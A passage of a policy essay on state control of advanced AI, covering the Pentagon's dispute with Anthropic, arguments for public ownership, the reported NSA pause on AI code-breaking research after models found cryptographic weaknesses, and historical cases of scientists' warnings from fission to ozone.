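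But two administrations had accepted them, and Ball pointed out that military contracts often restrict how a product may be used. The Pentagon could have canceled the contract and told its other suppliers not to agree to similar terms. Instead, it threatened the company's survival. Ball considered this an attack on private property and free speech. He imagined the military asking Google for everyone's search records and punishing the company for refusing. A government that can do that may still pay for what it takes, but the owner cannot set terms or refuse the deal.

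Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI risk and other global problems, thought Thompson had slipped from predicting what governments do to telling people to accept it. A powerful government may well punish a company that resists it, but that does not make the punishment lawful or right.

Wiblin also doubted that fear of AI's power explained what the Pentagon did. A government worried about private companies building something like nuclear weapons would presumably have restricted the whole industry, tried to stop designs leaking to China and asked Congress for new laws. Instead, the Pentagon punished one company and signed with another that was building much the same thing. This is a strong objection to using Thompson's argument to explain the dispute, but it does little to weaken his prediction about much more powerful AI.

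Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the democratic argument more directly. He said that even under a simple contract rule, someone must decide what counts as an autonomous weapon, or as defense, and he thought elected leaders should do so. Wiblin conceded that this could justify finding another supplier. But he thought Luckey had confused control of the military with control of everyone the military wants to hire, since people in a democracy can refuse to work on projects they oppose. He also cited a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to oppose it.

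Whether Anthropic was claiming power over the military or only refusing a job depends partly on details. Some of them favor the company. Its two prohibitions were written promises that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But Michael said that Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials could call the company for permission when they needed an exception. A company that grants exceptions during an operation has some say over that operation, so the Pentagon's complaint was fair on this point.

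Thompson's prediction has not come true so far. Nine months after the designation, Anthropic was still fighting it in court and had sold shares to the public, while parts of the government used its newest models. This may only be because AI was not yet powerful enough to force the choice he described.

### Regulating AI as a weapon

Smith also proposed controls on the public's use of AI. He argued that AI agents, programs that act on their own, could soon help an angry teenager arrange a biological attack. Until recently an AI model could only explain how to do harm, but an agent might carry out many of the steps. Governments license guns and ban tanks, yet anyone could use AI agents with almost no safeguards except those the companies had built in.

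He considered the objection that governments let most adults drive, even though cars can kill crowds of people, because banning cars would wreck the economy. AI agents may be just as useful. But few people had thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001, and he suspected that governments had left AI agents alone mainly because nobody had yet used one in a terrible attack.

His comparison with guns doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. In his example, the teenager still needs a laboratory to make the virus and send it to him, so a government could check what laboratories make, and for whom, without licensing every AI user. Those checks wouldn't help against cyberattacks, which may require only a computer.

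Weapons laws also rarely bind the state that passes them. A country that bans private ownership of tanks still keeps tanks for its army. If governments treated AI the same way, they might protect the public from terrorists and criminals while their armies kept using the most dangerous models.

### Would a public owner be more careful?

Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI but opposed it when the Pentagon tried to impose it. Wiblin answered that someone can support giving a fire chief the power to close streets for safety and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. So it matters what the government wants to do with its control.

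In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted more caution than the government did about two military uses. In June the government was stricter than Anthropic about letting foreigners use its models. In both cases officials worried more about losing control of the technology than about how they might use it themselves.

Competition between labs is a serious argument for public ownership. A private lab that slows down may lose customers and investors to a rival, even if every lab would prefer to slow down. A government that owned all the leading labs could end that race within its borders. It could also afford to leave a profitable model unreleased.

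Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalization on the simpler ground that nobody should privately own a weapon of mass destruction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 percent public stake partly so that the government can block harmful decisions. But the government would also receive half of any profits, so it would lose money whenever its directors voted for delay.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued since 2023 for a "public option", in which governments would build their own AI models and offer them alongside private ones. They want people to have an alternative whose makers answer to the public rather than to shareholders. This could reduce the power of a few companies over ordinary users. But it would not stop those companies from building something dangerous, and a public lab under pressure to keep up might join the race.

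Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He also thought pauses were futile because many countries would not give up abilities that their adversaries were developing. He preferred informal standards and cooperation among many organizations to centralized control. Thierer was writing about a world authority, but rivalry between countries would also affect an American public monopoly. It could end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI and still be under pressure to beat China.

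The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to run a state monopoly, shows how a public owner can fail. It was supposed to both promote nuclear energy and keep it safe, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. In the 1950s, the commission assured people living near its Nevada test site that the explosions would not endanger them. It wanted to continue its tests, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check its assurances. In 1990, Congress apologized to those harmed by the fallout and offered them compensation.

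State custody of nuclear weapons also had successes. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and no private group has obtained one. But the United States built about 31,000 warheads by the late 1960s. A government can guard each weapon carefully while showing little restraint in how many it builds. An AI program might likewise have excellent security and still train more powerful models as fast as possible.

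A state that owned advanced AI would also hold enormous power over its citizens. Smith feared that the head of a company with a superintelligent AI could become "Emperor of Earth". A president who controlled that AI would have the same power and an army. Ball warned readers not to equate government control with democratic control, and thought laws limiting the government's use of AI would be extremely important. He preferred the kind of oversight applied to banks over state ownership, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026).

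Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a separate company that could turn down a contract. If the government owned the labs, opponents of a surveillance program would have to rely on Congress, the courts and employees willing to resign. Public ownership therefore looks most attractive to people who mainly fear an accident caused by commercial competition, and least attractive to those who mainly fear what a government might do with AI.

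### Control by degrees

The US may never face a clear choice between private and state control of AI. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the US government would gain control of AI labs gradually, without a new Manhattan Project. In the 1940s, the Army built much of what it needed for the atomic bomb. AI, however, already has huge private investment, tens of thousands of workers and customers throughout the economy, so taking it over would be legally and politically difficult.

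Cheng and Katzke also thought a takeover would usually be unnecessary and full ownership would be a last resort. The government has many tools, from security requirements to a say in how a company is run, and can combine them to address each new national security concern. They expected officials to use more of these tools as AI became more powerful, until regulation was hard to distinguish from nationalization.

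The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. Officials threatened to compel Anthropic's work, excluded it from contracts, restricted its exports and arranged to examine new models before release, all without taking ownership. The Cairo Review published a similar prediction that year. But the forecast is hard to disprove, because almost any increase in control short of a sudden seizure would fit it.

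Control also loosened at times. The Commerce Department soon relaxed its June order, and Lin struck down one version of the designation. Courts and customers can push back against a single measure more easily than against a government that already owns the company.

Gradual control works against caution, however, because nobody ever has to decide whether the whole arrangement makes AI safer. Each agency uses the tool it has for its own purpose. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on military use and the Commerce Department wanted to keep certain models from foreigners, but neither was deciding whether companies should train the next, more powerful model.

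## What followed when AI companies reported code-breaking advances?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies privately told US officials that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. News organizations reported that the NSA then asked the companies to stop looking for more. This is the closest recent case to a private warning by developers followed by state control, although most of the evidence for the control comes from anonymous sources.

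### Sixty hours on HAWK

The first public sign of this ability came on July 28, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. A digital signature lets a message's recipient check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break today's two main public-key systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, was considering HAWK as a possible standard.

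Mythos took 60 hours and about $100,000 to cut HAWK's effective key strength in half, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces that work by far more than half. A system with 128 bits of strength should take 2^128 steps to break, while one with 64 bits takes 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

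The other attack was on AES, the Belgian-designed cipher that replaced DES. The full version of AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer. Mythos made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster.

Neither result endangered any system in use, and an attack on seven rounds may never extend to ten. But experts had reviewed HAWK for years, and that kind of review is the main reason people trust the codes they already use.

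### The pause, according to unnamed sources

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

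The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted any further research done by a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Three days later, Reuters cited two people who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google had practically stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic had been "in a holding pattern" since October.

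VandeHei, writing the same day, said it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Both reports could be right if a company stopped most of the work but continued some of it. The pause did not stop every publication. On November 30, Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new quantum-resistant codes, after showing them to the government and outside cryptographers. The papers may have been finished work that was waiting for review.

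It is also unclear how much choice the companies had. Reuters's sources described a request, but the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian says the NSA has "already imposed" a shutdown (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Companies that want the same government to approve their models and contracts may find a request hard to refuse. As of December 7, neither the NSA nor any of the companies had confirmed the pause outright.

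### The public warning

The first official statement came on December 2, when the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency said that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The government cited the companies' disclosures as a reason for its public advice, but no official has given a reason for the pause.

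The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the milder joint statement. The two are probably compatible. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means, so a weakness can threaten information that must stay secret for years, even if nobody can exploit it today.

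The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes. It also told them to remove several methods it does not approve for those networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not say anyone has broken those methods.

This move had begun before the warning. In June, Trump had ordered agencies to finish it by 2035 and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Around the start of October, the NSA announced measures under that order and cited only the threat from quantum computers. The companies' discoveries seem to have made an existing policy more urgent.

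Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the government's call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards and told organizations to adopt them faster. Soghoian complained that NIST named no weak codes and seemed to be discussing Anthropic's published papers instead of the secret findings.

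Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods on the NSA's list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He reasoned much as Flerov had from the missing physics papers in 1942. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. These reports remain unconfirmed, and the NSA may have listed the curves only because it does not currently approve them for national security systems.

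The vagueness caused problems. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian feared that organizations would rush their upgrades and accidentally take important systems offline.

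### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards or immediately threaten the public.

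OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

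The statement does not mention a pause. It also withholds the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how soon the NSA's request followed the companies' reports, or which company reported first.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA had briefed the center.

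### The rules under consideration

Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing three kinds of rules and had shown its proposals to the companies. The first would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The second would let the NSA see any significant code-breaking findings first. The third would limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in codes.

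Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. If the government imposed clearances, Reuters wrote, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s. Officials often require clearances for secret government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

The legal basis is hard to see. A secrecy order, like those of 1978, applies only to a patent application, and a company has no reason to seek a patent on a secret way to break codes. Officials also can't ordinarily classify a company's own mathematics, because the government does not control it. But a contract might give the government that control, so if the small team worked for the NSA, the agency could probably classify its results. Leonard Adleman turned down the NSA's money in 1980 because he feared the agency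 would classify his work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun to do what the third set of rules would require. But a cryptographer testing a code makes the same requests as a criminal attacking it. The companies' safeguards apply to "widely used cryptography", so researchers might still be free to test new schemes like HAWK before anyone depends on them. A broader government rule could stop that testing too.

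Clearances would be especially hard on foreign researchers. One of Reuters's sources said the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. US companies employ experts all over the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. In 1940 Britain similarly barred Frisch and Peierls from the committee studying their own idea.

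Excluding foreigners might also weaken the research. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team including researchers in the Netherlands designed the cryptographic method HAWK. Such researchers understand the new codes best and would have to repair any flaw that an American model found.

### Models the government turned back

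VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials kept it hidden.

He named no model, company or official, and did not say what the reviewers objected to. But his claim fits an earlier account in Leicht's *Locked Down*, which describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" before Anthropic could release Fable 5. To satisfy the administration, the company had to explain and demonstrate the filters that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

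If VandeHei is right, the review is much stronger than the voluntary system in Trump's June 2 order. The companies may be accepting it to avoid another export order like the one on June 12.

Holding back a dangerous model can protect the public, and VandeHei called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". But when the review is secret, outside experts cannot tell whether officials rejected a model for good reasons. It is also unknown whether intelligence agencies are allowed to use a model withheld from the public, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos.

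### Who should decide?

On a December 6 podcast, Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when." He described encryption as something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his remark does not commit him to supporting government control of other AI research.

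The day before, OpenAI had signed a statement with a different emphasis. It cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, as saying that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Altman may accept the government's right to decide and still think it decided badly.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that attempts to break codes make cryptography stronger. She wanted researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but not to slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

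So she would delay publishing an attack but not searching for it, whereas the NSA reportedly asked for the search to stop. Stopping the search leaves less for China to steal, but it also means defenders know less about which codes to replace first, just as governments and companies are rushing to replace them.

Soghoian objects to the control itself. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, and he expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans cannot. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST represent it publicly instead of the NSA. He understands that the experts who know about the findings have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and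 independent experts also have doubts about the proposed rules, which they think would hurt national security.

The history of cryptography mostly supports Soghoian's view, but the NSA is in a better position than it was in the 1970s. The new attacks came from unreleased models that only a few companies have, so officials could reach most of the American work by contacting three firms.

That advantage may not last long. One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI in general, and a pause in one subject does not slow the rest of a company's work. Still, if they are roughly right, Chinese companies could find the same weaknesses long before most of the world has changed its codes, so a short delay would mainly help whoever can upgrade first.

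### A cautious pause or the first step of appropriation?

There is a good case that the NSA was being careful. Researchers who find a serious software flaw commonly tell the maker and keep quiet until the maker has a fix. Here millions of organizations need the fix, and putting it in place will take years. The agency also told the public to change codes sooner, which will make its own spying harder. If it had only wanted to exploit the weaknesses, it would have had reason to say nothing.

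Even after the warning, the NSA could still use the new methods on countries that are slow to upgrade, and on old foreign messages if it has been storing them, as it says its adversaries do. The NSA also briefed the British, but that is not conclusive either, because their cyber center belongs to GCHQ, Britain's own code-breaking agency and a close partner of the NSA.

The argument that this amounts to appropriation rests on the reported measures taken together. A small team would continue the work in coordination with the NSA, and its members would need government clearances. The companies would supply the models and the talent, while the NSA would see the results before anyone else and get the first use of them. Soghoian already speaks of the government "nationalising" the research. Wartime secrecy around fission grew by similar steps until the Army ran it.

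Even so, the NSA had not taken over any of this work by December 7, as far as anyone has reported. The companies still owned their models, and the rules were only proposals. Seeing the findings first could also help the agency warn others sooner. The result so far has been state control, though it may well be cautious.

The pause would count as restraint in the strict sense only if it also bound the NSA. Nobody has reported that the agency stopped its own code-breaking research or promised not to use what the companies told it. A public commitment to use the findings only for defense would be strong evidence of caution, though outsiders would find it hard to verify. Evidence that the NSA was using the findings to read foreign messages while the companies' research was paused would show that the pause was not restraint in this sense.

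It also matters who learns the details and when. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks the process is biased. If NIST and the people who maintain encryption software get the technical details quickly, the findings are being used for defense. If only people with security clearances ever see them, the public will have to trust the NSA's advice, and many cryptographers distrust the agency.

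Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, the companies had accidentally discovered one of its secrets, and the pause might be protecting an old way of spying. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, but an ally might not know everything the NSA knows.

The terms of the pause would also help distinguish caution from state control. A pause looks like caution if it ends on a fixed date or once important systems have changed their codes, but one that only the NSA can end gives the agency lasting power over the research. In the voluntary review of the 1980s, authors could appeal the NSA's objections and publish anyway. Nobody has reported a similar right for the AI companies' researchers.

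Most of these facts are secret, but some evidence should soon be public because NIST has promised an earlier timetable for retiring older codes. If the timetable retires some codes much sooner than others, defenders will learn roughly where the weakness is without learning how to exploit it.

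## Would states have taken control without the warnings?

In July 2026 Anthropic published its attack on HAWK. The NSA employs many mathematicians, so it would probably have seen where AI code-breaking was heading even if no company had told it privately, and it might have asked for the same pause a few months later. In most cases where a state took control after a warning, it is similarly doubtful whether the warning made the difference, so a fair test also has to include warnings that ended in restraint.

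### Ozone, germs and embryos

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers then put in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from that light. Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs that September.

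The chemical industry disputed the science on CFCs for years. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. They later extended this to a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

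No country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, hoped to sell the substitutes. Governments were less thorough in restricting related chemicals that had a military use. Armed forces used gases called halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks. Under the protocol, rich countries stopped making new halons in 1994 but could go on using existing ones, and the Pentagon keeps a reserve.

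Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a different kind of decision, since the United States had been making them for more than 25 years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, began arguing against them after working at the government's arms control agency in 1963. He helped organize a petition for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, and about 5,000 scientists signed it. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress started asking questions. Nixon's defense secretary requested a review the next year, and Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser who oversaw it.

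Meselson argued that germ weapons were dangerous, and also that the United States would be better off if nobody had them. They could be cheap and kill on a huge scale, so they would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. Nixon thought the country could do without germ weapons, and he gave them up entirely that November. He did not think the same of chemical weapons, which the petition had also covered. In the same statement he promised only that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and the Army kept its nerve gas.

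The third case concerns changes to human genes that children would inherit. In 2012 researchers turned CRISPR, a defense system found in bacteria, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. By March 2015 several groups of scientists were urging their colleagues not to make babies from edited embryos, because any mistake could pass to later generations. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium.

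No worldwide treaty followed, but many countries already had bans. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do so. Generals have shown little interest in embryo editing, which would take about eighteen years to produce adults old enough to enlist. The pressure to go ahead comes from would-be parents and from companies that hope to serve them.

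### Twelve cases side by side

In the first six rows of the table, officials could expect possession to bring a military or intelligence advantage. In the other six, they could expect little or none.

| Case | Who warned | What they asked for | Advantage in possession? | Could the state have learned otherwise? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–41 | Physicists | Research, then a bomb | Yes | Partly, from journals | Appropriated it, though Germany's project stayed small |
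| Fission, 1944–46 | Physicists | Limits and international control | Yes | It already had the bomb project | Kept the bomb and the secrecy |
| Nerve agents, 1936–58 | Company chemists | Nothing | Yes | Germany required inventors to report | Appropriated them |
| Germ weapons, 1939–43 | Banting; a US academy committee | Preparation, including weapons | Officials thought so | Yes, officials already suspected | Appropriated the research |
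| Cryptography, 1975–80 | Mainly the NSA; academics warned of weak codes | NSA: limits on publishing; academics: stronger codes | Yes, for spying | Yes, from journals | Tried to control it and mostly failed |
| AI, 2023–26 (US) | Developers | Licensing, audits, a slower pace | Yes | Yes, by testing models | Mostly carried on, with some control and state use |
| Germ weapons, 1969 (US) | Biologists | An end to the program | Little for a nuclear power | It already had the weapons | Restraint |
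| Ozone, 1974–87 | Chemists | A ban on CFCs | None | Later, from the ozone hole | Restraint |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 (US) | Biologists | A pause, then safety rules | Little, in Washington's view | Yes, from journals | Restraint |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–14 (US) | Government advisers | Publication without key details | Little | Yes, it had funded the work | Sought limits on publication, later paused funding |
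| Heritable gene editing, 2015–21 | Biologists | A moratorium | None soon | Yes, from journals | Restraint, country by country |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Biologists | That nobody make them | Little | Eventually | Not much yet; some funders hold back |

The state did not accept a serious limit on itself in response to the warning in any of the first six cases. It did in five of the other six, and the exception is mirror bacteria, where governments have hardly begun to decide. If advantage had nothing to do with restraint, there would be about a 1 in 66 chance of all five restrained cases falling in the same group of six.

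Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, told the United Nations that no country would give up "winning weapons" until it could be sure of its own security, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He wanted protection against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. States gave up CFCs without needing such protection.

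In the three clearest cases of appropriation, the warners asked the state to investigate or build a weapon, or asked for nothing. When physicists asked for limits in 1944 and 1945, and when AI developers did so in the 2020s, governments mostly continued what they were already doing. No plea for restraint in the twelve cases clearly caused a state to seize a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

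### Why the pattern is weaker than it looks

Advantage is partly a matter of what officials believe. In 1969 the US government concluded that it could do without germ weapons, while the Soviet government considered the same weapons and expanded its program. The two governments also differed over gene splicing. Anyone who fills in the column on advantage already knows what each government decided, and can easily infer officials' beliefs from those decisions. A better test would use estimates of military value that officials wrote down before they chose.

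People also remember cases because they make good stories. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, explains that after Hiroshima the US government inserted Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official account of the bomb. If a famous pacifist had thought the weapon necessary, it was harder for others to object. The best-known warning in the history of technology therefore owes part of its fame to the state that built the bomb. Nobody has a comparable list of warnings that officials ignored.

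The table also leaves out technologies, such as radar, that states took up although no one had warned they were dangerous. In January 1935 the British Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio expert, whether a death ray was possible. He replied that it was not, but that radio waves might detect aircraft. The ministry tested the idea within weeks and built a secret chain of radar stations.

Publications and demonstrations can alert a state just as warnings can, and sometimes they prompt the warnings. The physicists who wrote to the British and German governments in April 1939 were reacting to the second French paper on fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the French had refused to withhold it partly because a press release wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result. If they had withheld it, officials might have heard about chain reactions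 later, but the letters would probably have come later too.

A demonstration can reveal even more than a paper. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked, which had been the most expensive thing to find out. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes their effort and the similar views of Manhattan Project veterans who argued that there was "no secret to be kept" because Soviet scientists could discover the same physics.

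War and rivalry can also produce both the warnings and the control. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, accepted the censorship of American fission papers in June 1940, as the French army was collapsing. He wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that scientists were now "essentially on a war basis". The same events frightened the officials who later took over the work. A historian who looks only at the scientists' letters and the government's response could easily conclude that the letters caused the response, when the war had produced both.

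### Fission without the letters

Fission is the best case for asking what states would have done without the warnings, because historians know a lot about what each government could have read. By the fall of 1939, scientists had openly published the findings that uranium atoms could split, that each split released two or three neutrons and that the rare form uranium-235 split most readily. Weart lists the important results that scientists later withheld, including the use of carbon in a reactor, the possibility of making plutonium and, above all, the finding that a country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

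Journalists had fewer doubts than the physicists. In the spring of 1939, *New York Times* writer William Laurence told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles wide. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) conclude in *Nuclear Fission* that "no literate scientist or layman in 1939 need have been unaware" that atomic bombs were conceivable. A government could learn from a newspaper that the weapon was possible in principle, but not that a bomb was feasible during the war.

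**Germany.** The German army was interested in fission before anyone wrote to it. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that after the first French paper appeared in March 1939, the head of the army's weapons research told his staff to collect everything published on fission. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army about a month later, so their letter probably brought its project forward by a few weeks at most. The German project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about $2 million, a thousandth of the American total. The army gave it up in 1942, when its leaders wanted weapons they could have within nine months.

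Popp and de Klerk also argue that the German scientists avoided progress, even on a reactor, to keep political leaders from taking an interest in a bomb. If that is right, saying little worked better than any plea for restraint during the war. But it is hard to establish people's motives from experiments they did not do. Popp and de Klerk accept that shortages, mistakes and poor management also held the project back, but don't think these explain everything.

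In Britain, one warning probably made a large difference. George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College, took the April paper to officials, and four days after it appeared a minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium. Interest then faded. The government's chief scientific adviser doubted that anyone could make a bomb, and Badash and colleagues think Britain was close to dropping the research. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons of uranium.

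No journal had published the smallest amount of pure uranium-235 that could explode, although a 1939 paper by Peierls explained how to calculate such amounts. Anyone advising the government could have done the calculation, but for months nobody did. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, was already studying the problem at Liverpool and might have been the next to solve it. Frisch and Peierls plausibly saved Britain between six months and a year.

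Einstein's letter probably sped up the American program by a few months at most. Three days after Enrico Fermi's briefing in March 1939, an admiral recommended that the Navy pay for research. The Navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, which did the work but declined the money. Badash and colleagues think a bomb project was likely even without Einstein. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* presents the opposite argument, that without the letter there would have been no atomic bombs, or at least none as early as 1945.

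Wellerstein's argument is stronger, since the Americans changed their minds only because of the British findings. Without those findings, he thinks the United States probably would not have had a bomb ready in the summer of 1945. A delay of six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate, since American scientists were making progress of their own.

Such a delay might have changed how the war ended, so a warning can matter a great deal even if it changes only the timing. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and planned to invade Japan that November. If the bomb would have come even six months later without the British report, the United States might not have used it on Hiroshima.

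**The Soviet Union.** Soviet scientists had an official uranium commission by July 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The German invasion interrupted their research, and *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says it resumed after intelligence arrived about work abroad. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the spies' reports were a trick to make the country waste money, and that material from the British spy John Cairncross later eased some of his doubts.

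Wilson Center's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) restarted the work in September 1942 and required the Academy of Sciences to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or fuel was possible. It gives no reason for the decision, so it doesn't show whether Georgy Flerov's letter to Stalin had any effect. The letter probably advanced the decision by a few months at most. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet project, estimate that intelligence brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year. Hiroshima would have led to a crash program in any case.

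These estimates are informed guesses. Wellerstein cautions that nobody can change one thing in the past and know what would have followed. The national programs also influenced one another. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum had revived British work, and Soviet spies were reporting on that work, so the one memorandum probably sped up three governments' programs. Counting those governments as three separate successes for danger warnings would exaggerate the evidence.

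### Does every powerful technology end up under state control?

If states always take control of technologies that affect their power, warnings can change little except when that happens. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that every such technology "has been brought under government authority in national security applications", whatever its developers wanted. His examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch and cryptography, and he says AI could not be an exception.

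The phrase "in national security applications" makes this claim much easier to defend, because a government always decides what its own soldiers and spies may use, from weapons to boots. But if Grogan means that the state ends up controlling who else can have the technology, the internet and cryptography are counterexamples. The US military runs its own classified networks, but billions of people use the public internet without its permission. Grogan himself says that cryptography spread beyond the reach of regulators.

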